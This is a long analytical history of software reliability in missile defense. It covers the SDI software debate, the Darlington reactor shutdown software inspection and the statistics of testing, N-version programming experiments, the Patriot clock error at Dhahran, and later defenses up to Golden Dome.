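Parnas argued that the defense would leave the United States weaker and said it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". Weizenbaum said that nobody could write software for a system whose specifications they could not know in advance. Seitz outlined a defense organized as a hierarchy. According to Bowyer's longer account of the debate, Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchies well, that this one would match the physical arrangement of the satellites, and that it would divide the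 software into parts that people could build and test separately. Cohen answered points from Parnas's essays and suggested that "maybe we can make size be an asset rather than a liability". In a decentralized defense, a larger system would have more stations to spare.

Both sides gave some ground. Parnas said that his argument did not depend on the program's size, which meant giving up the critics' most popular figure, 10 million lines of code. Seitz quoted the panel's finding that feasibility was "very sensitive" to the choice of architecture, which amounted to admitting that the software for a badly chosen design might be impossible to build. Some people in the audience laughed when Dertouzos mentioned that planners wanted a "consistent, distributed database" of missile tracks, because computer scientists know how hard it is to keep a distributed database consistent.

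Bowyer later compared SDI with five other uses of computers: chess, telephone switching, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets. He listed six things that make software hard to design and test, such as strict deadlines, an intelligent opponent, and an opponent who controls when the action starts. Only SDI had all six. Fighter jets came closest, but their computers did not have to coordinate with others over a distance. The panel's design would have reduced the difficulty of coordination but not the other five.

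Bowyer concluded that Seitz had not answered Parnas's point about testing. That is a fair assessment of Seitz's argument at MIT, as Bowyer reconstructed it, but less fair to the panel's report, which did answer the point. The report's answer depended on an assumption about common faults that nobody had checked.

### John McCarthy and other defenders

McCarthy defended SDI before the panel's design became public, and his argument did not depend on that design. In *Statement on SDI*, an August draft, McCarthy (1985) responded to press reports about Parnas and Ralston. "There may be a controversy within the computer science community," he wrote, "but it's not about computer science." Some large software projects had failed and others had succeeded, and he thought success depended on a clear plan, good management, enough money and basic technical feasibility. He believed researchers had not fully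 explored methods for making programs reliable when ordinary debugging was too dangerous.

In his letter of July 31, McCarthy compared the telephone network's 14,000 interconnections with an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and said that engineers could simulate battles "more stressing than a real attack". Engineers can make a simulated attack bigger than a real one, but they cannot be sure that it is more surprising.

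McCarthy's working notes contain two better arguments. He observed that the software's requirements were completely unknown, because nobody had decided which sensors and weapons to use, and that therefore no estimate of its size was better than any other. This is a reasonable objection to critics who relied on the figure of 10 million instructions, but it also makes it hard to see how he could be confident of success.

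He also pointed out that the Soviet devices for getting through the defense would depend on "computer programs that are hard to debug", which the critics rarely mentioned. Soviet engineers could not test their decoys against the real American defense, just as the Americans could not test the defense against the real decoys. This makes it less likely that every surprise in the battle would favor the attacker. The attacker would still have some advantages, since he could choose when to attack and some decoys need little or no software.

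McCarthy (1987) complained in *sdi debate*, a set of notes from that December, that critics had refuted proposals before anyone made them. He wrote that the defense needed neither AI nor automatic verification, though both might help. He also proposed a useful study to determine objectively what fraction of delays, disasters and cost overruns came from programming difficulties, but noted that neither side seemed inclined to do it.

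According to Gordon, Cohen testified in the Senate in December 1985 that many critics emphasized software because progress on sensors and other technologies had undercut their older objections. That may have been true of some opponents, but Parnas had spent his career on software and had no older objection to abandon.

### A partial defense

McCarthy wrote in his notes of July 1985, "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." The Eastport Study Group took a similar view of the first versions of the defense, which it valued mainly for making a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. But it thought that by 2000 to 2010 a defense could be good enough that no Soviet planner could reasonably count on success, and that the United States would then no longer have to depend solely on the threat of retaliation.

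In the example of the 1,000 interceptors, a 5 percent chance of total failure would be far too high for a country that had scrapped its missiles, but a Soviet general would face a 95 percent chance of losing about 800 of his first 1,000 warheads.

This reply largely defeats the claim that only nearly perfect software would be worth having. It leaves three other difficulties.

The Soviet Union could respond to a partial defense by building more warheads. Worden told the Stanford audience that SDIO therefore required the defense to destroy a warhead for less than it would cost the Soviet Union to add one or to protect it with countermeasures. He put the cost of a deployed warhead at $20 million to $30 million, and said that faster-burning rockets, which would be harder to hit, would raise it to about $100 million. SDIO thought the defense could have a cost advantage of about ten to one. No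 design had yet been chosen, so that estimate deserves little more confidence than the estimates of the software's size.

Another objection, which Weizenbaum had made, is that an attacker could go around the defense. In the RISKS-FORUM Digest, the computer scientist John Shore wrote that this was right about an enemy who wanted to explode a few bombs, since there were easier ways to deliver them than by missile, but probably wrong about one who wanted to destroy the country's missile forces. Weizenbaum also objected to using technology to solve a moral problem. McCarthy answered that moral progress had been slow and that technology had sometimes done better, as contraception had in reducing unhappiness.

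The third difficulty is that part of the defense might fire by mistake, and making the stations independent raises that risk. If each of 100 stations had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of firing without cause, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 1 in 10. The panel answered that a single group of stations could require the same human authorization as the entire system. Borning thought that accidentally firing the defense would be less serious than accidentally launching a nuclear missile, but he feared that it would set off alerts in the rest of the American forces and then in the Soviet ones. SDIO's director, General James Abrahamson, had suggested leaving important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning replied that a crisis was the worst possible time for such an accident.

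The argument over goals continued in the letters pages of *Science* in 1986. Lin had written about deterrence as the main purpose of the defense. Cohen and Seitz answered that the word "deterrence" appeared only three times in the panel's report and that "it was not our charter to propose national policy". They were entitled to leave policy to others, but whether the software was feasible depended on what the defense was for, and the panel itself had noted that the military had not yet worked out what it required. McCarthy still listed "how good is good enough" among his questions when he prepared for his debate two years later.

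## Reactor shutdown software at Darlington and the arithmetic of testing

In mid-1987, two years after he left the SDI panel, David Parnas began advising Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, on a much smaller piece of software. Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity company, was building four reactors at Darlington, east of Toronto, and wanted computers to decide when to shut them down in an emergency. No Canadian nuclear plant had relied on software for safety before. The regulator licensed the software in February 1990, and Parnas agreed that it should. The case helps show how much evidence one of SDI's leading critics wanted before he would accept software that lives depended on.

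### The Darlington shutdown systems

Each reactor had two shutdown systems. To stop the reaction, one dropped 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injected gadolinium nitrate solution. Each system had three sets of sensors and computers and acted if two of the three signaled a shutdown. The two systems used different makes of computer and different programming languages, and both were separate from the computers that ran the reactor day to day.

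The programs were short. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, reported about 26,000 lines for the two systems together, but much of this was comments for human readers. They were given a count of 2,547 lines for the first system without comments.

The regulator told Ontario Hydro in 1982 that it had no objection in principle to computers. By 1987 the regulator's staff could not tell from the documents whether the programs met the requirements. Parnas reached the same conclusion and recommended that Ontario Hydro rewrite the software using information hiding, document it properly and test it with random inputs. In December 1987 the company arranged a meeting to explain to Parnas his "misconceptions" about the design.

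Ontario Hydro refused to rewrite the programs. It had modeled them on a hardware shutdown system at an older plant, it knew of no safety problem in them, and it thought new code might be more dangerous than old code with a good history. This worry was reasonable because corrections to programs often introduce new errors. In January 1989, with the two sides at an impasse, Parnas proposed a mathematical inspection of the existing software.

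### Comparing two sets of tables

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the steps:

1. One team rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables that gave the correct output for every combination of inputs.
2. Another team worked backward from the code and made a table for each part of the program, showing what it actually did.
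3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and analyzed every difference.
4. The company presented the results to the regulator at a meeting run by an independent consultant.

Suppose that a system must shut the reactor down when the pressure reaches 100 units, but the programmer has written "greater than 100".

| Pressure | Required | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | Keep running | Keep running |
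| Exactly 100 | Shut down | Keep running |
| Above 100 | Shut down | Shut down |

Testing the program at 90 and 110 would not reveal the error, but comparing the tables row by row would, because the rows have to cover every possible pressure.

The teams did nearly all of this by hand, using spreadsheets to draw the tables. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each system. Parnas had written that inspectors need "quiet time to think", but Kelly, who worked on the inspection for the company, recalled in the talk *Parnas Tables* working 60 to 70 hours a week in an office without doors. The company hired Alan Wassyng for six weeks, and he stayed for nearly ten months.

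Inspection of the first system began in August 1989. When it ended in November, the regulator let Ontario Hydro run a reactor at 1 percent of full power. It issued the full-power license in February, after the inspection of the second system.

### What the inspection cost and what it found

Craigen and colleagues estimated that the work took about 35 person-years and cost C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly put the cost at more than $18 million, but he calculated this from 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year, about twice the largest number that the survey reported. Delay probably cost more. The survey estimated that problems with the shutdown software held up the license for at least two or three months, and each month cost C$20 million in interest. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the plant. Ontario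 Hydro had originally expected to save C$1 million by using computers.

The people involved disagreed about whether the inspection had made the reactors safer. In his lecture slides *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*, Parnas (2005) counted 218 discrepancies that had survived six years of careful testing. Kelly thought the companies had spent more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". According to the survey, which the regulator partly funded, most discrepancies did not matter, but a few affected safety, and programmers corrected the code.

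Kelly's other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, was that the inspectors had concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and had neglected the compiler, the timing and whether the requirements served their purpose. This is close to Brian Cantwell Smith's objection to proofs. Other checks addressed some of these gaps. Nancy Leveson, whom Ontario Hydro had hired, recommended working backward from possible accidents to see whether the software could cause them. This analysis found no error that could cause an accident, but it led to 42 changes.

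In its letter granting conditional approval, the regulator called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and ordered a redesign. Until the redesign was finished, the company could not change the existing programs, because the regulator thought it would have to repeat the entire inspection to judge whether a change was safe. For the new version, engineers used information hiding and verified the design and the code in separate, smaller steps. The regulator then checked a sample of the finished work that the developers could not have predicted.

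Parnas reported in 2005 that 15 years of use had revealed only one error in the shutdown software. This is encouraging, but emergencies are rare, so a shutdown program can run for years without encountering many of the situations it was designed to handle.

### How many tests are enough

Parnas did not think inspection could replace testing. Inspectors tend to overlook the same cases as programmers, whereas random tests can reach cases nobody thought of. Random tests also make it possible to estimate reliability, and *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) explains how with a simple formula.

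Suppose a program fails on at least one input in *h*. The chance that it passes one randomly chosen test is then at most 1 − 1/*h*, and the chance that it passes *N* independent tests is at most

(1 − 1/*h*)^*N*.

A program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each test has a 61 percent chance of passing 500 tests, but only a 0.7 percent chance of passing 5,000.

To be 99 percent confident that a program is better than this, engineers need enough tests that a program failing once in *h* would get through all of them no more than 1 time in 100. They set the formula equal to 0.01 and take logarithms:

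*N* = ln 0.01 ÷ ln(1 − 1/*h*).

The numerator is about −4.6, and when *h* is large, the denominator is very close to −1/*h*, so *N* is about 4.6 × *h*.

For one failure in 10,000 demands, this comes to about 46,000 tests without a failure, which would take 32 days at one test a minute. British guidelines allowed the nuclear industry to assume a failure rate no better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

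The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real emergencies in the right proportions and the program stays the same. If the program fails a test and a programmer corrects it, the count of tests starts again. Some errors appear only after a program has been running for a long time, so each test has to be a sequence of sensor readings rather than a single one. Parnas recommended resetting most of the program's memory regularly, which limits how long the sequences need to be.

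Someone also has to check the test results. When Parnas visited Darlington, the software had been running under test for months. He asked to see the results of one test and found a discrepancy. Nobody had noticed it because the staff who processed the results by hand were several months behind.

By this formula, SDI's engineers would have needed only 90 successful battles to be 99 percent confident that a missile defense would fail in fewer than one battle in 20. But the battles had to be realistic, with the real decoys and tactics, and nobody could stage even one.

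### One failure in a billion hours

Some other systems would take too long to test. Regulators of civil aircraft ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If each hour counts as one test, the formula requires 4.6 billion hours of testing, or about 525,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 525 years.

The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even at the required failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

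In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether engineers could avoid such long tests. One possible method was to measure how a program improved as programmers corrected it, and then extrapolate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed successive errors. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 errors to reach Butler and Finelli's standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. But the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years to appear. For five other programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

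Frequent errors show up first in testing, and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. A person who expects it to run for a million hours without failing after such a short test must have been nearly convinced before the test. A good record with earlier programs helps only a little. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is 11 in 12.

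Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem yet. Combining proof, testing and experience would justify more confidence than any of them alone, but still far too little to claim a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

These results concern what people can know about a system before it goes into service. They do not show that very reliable software is impossible or set one limit for every program, and some products have proved extremely reliable over years of use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in a newsletter retrospective titled *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their argument but complained that people kept citing them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they had never proposed. Faster computers had made much longer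 simulated tests possible, so engineers had to worry more about whether the equipment that ran the tests and judged the answers was correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers could measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If separately written programs failed independently, engineers could avoid the long tests by testing each program to a modest standard and multiplying the failure probabilities. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. The Eastport Study Group's case for a decentralized defense also depended on failures being independent.

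In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on the same million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000.

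If 27 programs fail that often and independently, two or more should fail together on about 170 of the million inputs, or fewer if some programs are much better than others. The programs actually failed together far more often than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Other researchers' experiments gave the same result.

Programs may fail together because their programmers made the same mistakes. But Littlewood and Strigini described another cause, which operates even if the programmers have nothing in common: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose every program gets 99 percent of inputs right and has a 10 percent chance of failing on any of the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. Instead, they do so once in 10,000,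 because all the failures fall among the same hard inputs.

The experiment caused a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of writing several versions, had said the method's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate programming would keep the versions from sharing errors. He had also suggested that developers might save money by combining versions that had not gone through the usual checks. Knight and Leveson's result made that suggestion look risky, and some people questioned the credibility of their experiment and later ones.

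Hatton, a software researcher, used the experimental data to argue that several versions would probably still be more reliable than one. Others replied that he had assumed this advantage would persist in better programs, and that it might not. Littlewood and Strigini took a middle position, arguing that several versions do improve reliability, but much less than they would if their failures were independent. This seems the best reading of the experiments. On this reading, the Eastport panel's advice to use different companies still holds, but a planner can't calculate the reliability of the whole system by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

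A more successful experiment could not have restored that confidence either. Butler and Finelli gave the example of programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. Engineers who tested them for a year would most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed the programs failed independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate of about three per 100 million hours, over 300 times too low.

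The other objection to N-version programming had been its cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again now that language models write programs cheaply.

### Why the inspection would not have worked for SDI

Darlington's engineers did not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, because a shutdown system matters only when something else has already gone wrong. For example, if a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year and the software failed once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected accident would happen about once in 10,000 years, even without the second shutdown system.

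Those working on the Darlington software also knew what it had to do. Nuclear engineers had long experience of how its inputs, such as pressure, coolant flow and neutron levels, behave in an accident, and no adversary was trying to deceive the shutdown system. SDI's programmers would have had to write similar tables for Soviet decoys they had never seen.

A reactor also has a safe state. If the computers could not determine the right response, they could shut it down. A needless shutdown was harmless to the public, but the company would lose revenue until the reactor restarted. By Kelly's figures, the whole station earned about $4 million to $7 million a day at full output. A missile defense had no equivalent safe state, because stopping in a doubtful case would let the warheads through and firing might set off alerts on both sides.

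The programs also differed enormously in size. At Darlington's rate of 35 person-years for 26,000 lines, inspecting 10 million lines would take more than 13,000 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the program's length. Technology could reduce this difference more easily than the others. Craigen and colleagues thought existing tools could already have automated much of the comparison, and a decentralized defense might have needed a shorter program at each station.

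Finally, the regulator could keep a finished plant from operating until the inspectors were done, and then forbid any change to the software while engineers designed its replacement. SDI's programmers would soon have had to change their software, since every new Soviet missile or American sensor might have required a revision, and the inspectors would have had to start again after each one.

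## The 1988 congressional review and the missile defenses built since

The US Congress wanted a judgment on SDI's software before anyone had written it, whereas the regulator at Darlington could examine finished programs. In its fiscal 1986 spending law, Congress ordered the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether SDI was feasible and could survive an attack, and asked specifically about the software. The office delivered a classified report in August 1987. The Defense Department would not release the last three chapters, on how the Soviet Union might fool or attack the defense, so the public version appeared without them in May 1988. The office complained that the chapters would have told the Soviets nothing new and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate".

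The study's advisory panel included people from both sides, among them Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport Study Group, though members did not have to endorse the result. In January 1987 the office held a workshop for people who had built large systems, such as telephone switches and the Safeguard missile defense. They all agreed that programmers should not start on SDI's software until somebody had clearly stated what the system had to do.

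### A "significant probability" of catastrophic failure

Frederick Brooks, who had dissented from parts of DARPA's plan for machine intelligence, told the Senate he saw no reason engineers could not build SDI's software with existing methods. He had also written that no invention was likely to improve software as quickly as electronics had improved hardware. The office quoted both opinions but was more interested in whether anyone would have grounds to trust the software the first time it ran in a war.

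The office accepted that the decentralized defense the Eastport panel proposed might need simpler software. But a station that gets no tracking data from its neighbors has to follow more objects itself and may have to identify decoys without help. Letting the stations share a little data would not help much, since exchanging a small amount reliably is nearly as hard as exchanging a large amount. The office also noted that the panel had not released the analysis behind its estimate that independent stations would need only 20 percent more shots.

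To judge how far people could trust SDI, the office listed features that dependable large systems have in common.

| Feature | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that do users little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar earlier systems to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |

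Two further features were a simple design and a disciplined development process, but nobody could yet say whether SDI would have them. Engineers who designed and maintained telephone switches told Congress that even in the telephone network, new equipment "rarely performs reliably" at first, and new software had about one error per thousand lines when it went into service.

The office also argued that the Soviet Union would control the pace of change, since each new Soviet decoy or tactic might force programmers to revise the software and test it again. In large systems, corrections eventually introduce errors faster than they remove them. The office therefore thought the software might never pass even its peacetime tests. That failure would at least be visible, whereas Parnas had worried mainly about software that passed its tests and then failed in war.

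The office concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure in the system's first battle, by which it meant a probability "large enough to take seriously". It defined catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance. A defense that should have destroyed 10,000 warheads but destroyed only 1,000 would meet this definition. The office admitted that the threshold was arbitrary, and it gave no figure for the probability.

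The office agreed with the Eastport panel that even an imperfect defense might make Soviet planners more cautious. SDI's first phase would have stopped at most a modest fraction of the warheads, so the United States might have accepted the risk of a software failure. But the office did not think the country would want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a system it had little confidence in.

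SDIO answered that the software problems were manageable and that it could test the system adequately, pointing out that the military had put Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ships into service without complete tests. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that engineers had developed Aegis under less severe constraints, and that nobody yet knew how well it would do in combat. Judging by its spending, SDIO did not appear to treat the software as urgent. Of about $276 million that it had spent or committed for battle management, some $78 million was for simulation, but only $2.5 million was for new methods of developing software and $3.1 million for making hardware and software tolerate faults.

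The press overstated the conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn't Work* reported that the defense "likely" would fail catastrophically. The directors of the office and of SDIO then wrote in a joint letter to *The Washington Post* that "significant probability" did not mean "likely". In *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that supported SDI, cited this letter as proof that the office considered the risk remote. That was also wrong, because a risk large enough to take seriously is not remote. A probability of 10 or 20 percent, for example, would fit both the report and the letter.

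### How SDI ended

SDIO wanted the president to be able to decide in 1993 whether to deploy the first phase, at an estimated cost of $69.6 billion to $87 billion. GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990) found that SDIO would not have tested that phase as an integrated system by then. The design was also still changing. In January 1990 SDIO had adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to orbit large numbers of small interceptors, each with its own sensors and computer. The plan was close to what the Eastport panel had wanted, but it reduced or removed the need for most of the other satellites in the 1988 design. GAO warned that nobody could settle the detailed requirements until the design stopped changing, and called a decision in 1993 "premature and fraught with high risk".

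In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the program toward defending against limited missile strikes, including accidental ones. SDIO relied heavily on simulations to show that Brilliant Pebbles would be useful. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*, those simulations tested whether the system would protect the country if engineers could build it and it worked as planned, so they could not show that it would work.

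Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the "end of the Star Wars era" in May 1993, after the country had spent more than $30 billion on SDI. He renamed SDIO and gave priority to defenses against shorter-range missiles. Army historian Lang (2018) writes in *SMDC History* that the collapse of the Soviet Union doomed the program. Spring (1993), in *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception*, argued that the program had not ended, because the government still planned to develop and deploy missile defenses.

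Software seems to have played a secondary part. It was one reason auditors advised against an early decision, but even perfect software would not have removed the others. The Office of Technology Assessment had found, for instance, that Soviet nuclear-armed rockets fired at the satellites could probably cripple the first phase. The main threat then disappeared before any president had to decide whether to trust the software, so Parnas's prediction was never tested directly.

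### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there did not fire at the missile. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, where a battery would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

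According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the trouble began with the way the computer kept time. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and to get seconds the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless string of digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the stored value was slightly too small. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that it was low by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million:

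- Each tick of the clock lost 0.1 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.0000000954 seconds.
- In 100 hours the clock ticked 3,600,000 times.
- The total loss was therefore 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds.

After detecting a possible Scud, the radar calculated the area where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside it. A timing error shifted that area away from the missile.

| Hours running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the search area in meters |
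|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system would lose a Scud once the shift reached about 137 meters, after some 20 hours. (GAO's distances imply a missile flying at 2,000 meters per second. At the speed it gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last figure would be about 575 meters, still far too much.)

Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. To predict a missile's position, the program needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are 0.34 seconds low, the errors cancel when the program subtracts one from the other. He found that programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but not in all of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it. The program therefore subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, so the 0.34-second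 error no longer canceled.

On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. It released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. GAO says the corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. According to Army documents cited in The Seattle Times' *patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), it reached Saudi Arabia on February 24, but nobody installed it in this battery until after the attack. Both may be right, because the tape still had to travel within the country.

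The failure fits the critics' account of software well. The designers had relied on an assumption about how people would use the system, and it stopped being true. Every battery running the same version had the same fault, so buying more batteries would not have helped if all of them had run for as long. But the Army could probably have found the fault without a war by leaving a Patriot on for a day while feeding it simulated Scuds, and it did run an endurance test after the failure.

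The Army also found and corrected the error during the war, though too late for the soldiers at Dhahran. It changed the Patriot's software six times in about half a year, partly because the Israelis had recorded how their batteries performed. American commanders had refused to attach recorders for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. Nobody could have made such corrections in the half-hour war that SDI's planners expected.

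### Disputed hits and friendly fire

It is still unclear how many Scuds the Patriots stopped in 1991. The Army eventually claimed success in more than 70 percent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel. Later in 1992 GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. The true rate could have been higher, since that figure counts only engagements with strong evidence. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied television footage and argued that the Patriots had destroyed almost no warheads.

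By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had improved the Patriot considerably. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriots had engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened areas they defended. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot's crew had very little time to question what they saw.

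The Defense Science Board blamed a poor match between the Patriot system and the war. The Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in 2003, most of what the radars detected was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, creating millions of chances for a mistake. If each chance carried a one in a million risk of a wrongful attack, two million chances would lead to two such attacks on average.

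These deaths support Borning's concern about time. In June 1980 officers had minutes to check the false missile reports against other sensors. A Patriot crew might have only seconds, so keeping a person in charge did little to protect the Tornado.

### The test record against long-range missiles

The system closest to SDI in purpose is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The government built it to stop a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. By the usual count, its interceptors hit their targets in about 60 percent of tests, which engineers had planned in advance. They succeeded in 11 of 19 tests between 1999 and March 2019, and again in December 2023.

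Software was only one cause of the failures. In December 2004 an interceptor shut itself down before launch because of what the program's director called a minor software error. In the next test, two months later, a support arm in the silo failed to move out of the way. *Political Pressure, Hasty Testing Marred Star Wars Program* describes an independent panel's earlier warning that short timetables and minimal flight testing were making failures in missile defense programs more likely.

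Officers can compensate for misses by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If four interceptors each have a 60 percent chance of hitting and their failures are independent, all four will miss only about 2.6 percent of the time. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others. The Pentagon's test office credited the system only with being able to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in 2016 that no test had been realistic.

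### Missile defense in recent wars

Defenses against shorter-range missiles have done much better, although the published success rates are hard to compare and come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate. Israel reported that it and its allies had stopped 99 percent of the drones and missiles that Iran fired in April 2024. That October, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, and satellite images showed more than 30 impacts at one Israeli air base. For the war of June 2025, in which Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles, Israel claimed a success rate of 86 percent. Israel does not try to shoot down missiles that are heading for empty ground, so a rate may be a share of all the missiles fired, of those that threatened something, or of those that the defense engaged.

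Even if the true rates were somewhat lower, these systems show that people can write useful software for missile defense. Their computers track many targets at once, predict where each will land and guide interceptors to them within minutes. Parnas's remark that nobody was "going to build this thing" was wrong if taken as a prediction about missile defenses in general.

The successes are much weaker evidence that anyone could trust a defense against a massive first attack. Israel and the United States improved their systems over many years of tests and real attacks, and in most of those attacks a missile that got through did limited damage. Critics said people needed this kind of experience before they could trust software. A large nuclear attack would give the defense no such practice, and a similar success rate would not be enough, because if the defense stopped 86 percent of 9,000 warheads,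 1,260 would still arrive.

Experience can also lose its value when the enemy adapts. The *Financial Times* reported, using Ukrainian air force data, that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September. Officials suspected that Russia had modified the missiles to swerve or dive steeply near the end of their flight. Monthly figures are rough, and a shortage of interceptors may have contributed, but the drop is a good example of Parnas's point that nobody could know the enemy's behavior in advance. Ukraine and its suppliers had time to respond because the war went on.

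### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump returned to something like Reagan's original goal by ordering a defense of the whole country against any attack from the air, including attacks by Russia and China. That May he presented the plan, now called Golden Dome, and said it would complete the job Reagan had started, with a success rate "very close to 100 percent". Trump's claim, if read as literally as Parnas read Reagan's, requires the software to meet the same extreme standard.

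The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), officials expect to combine new weapons and sensors with existing ones from several services, and call the result one of the most complex systems the department has ever built. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has called its command-and-control network the "secret sauce". Nine companies are helping to develop the network, which has much the same job as SDI's battle management software.

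Golden Dome's first two large tests concentrated on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, in line with the Eastport panel's advice not to leave the software until last. One of the tests took place in June 2026 at the White Sands range in New Mexico. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests covered greater distances than any before, and that his office wanted "to learn where failure is". He also said the design relied on "disaggregation", which sounds similar to decentralization. But joining many existing systems brings back a difficulty on Parnas's list, because each system has its own software, which different people will keep changing.

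Golden Dome is also meant to use AI. In 2025 the Missile Defense Agency invited companies to compete for related contracts worth up to $151 billion and asked them to use AI and machine learning where applicable. Because the design is secret, outsiders cannot tell which decisions the AI software would make or how engineers would check it.

Cost estimates for Golden Dome differ as widely as estimates of SDI's software once did. The Pentagon's figure is $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office put a similar system at nearly $1.2 trillion. *The Pentagon Says Golden Dome Costs $185 Billion* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that the two figures are not directly comparable. The budget office had to model its own design because none had been published.

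Physicists have again calculated some of the limits of missile defense. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that it would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit to stop ten North Korean missiles, launched in quick succession, while their engines were still burning. As with SDI, most of the interceptors would be out of range at any moment. The panel also expected many of the hardest problems, including telling warheads from decoys, to remain unsolved for at least 15 years.

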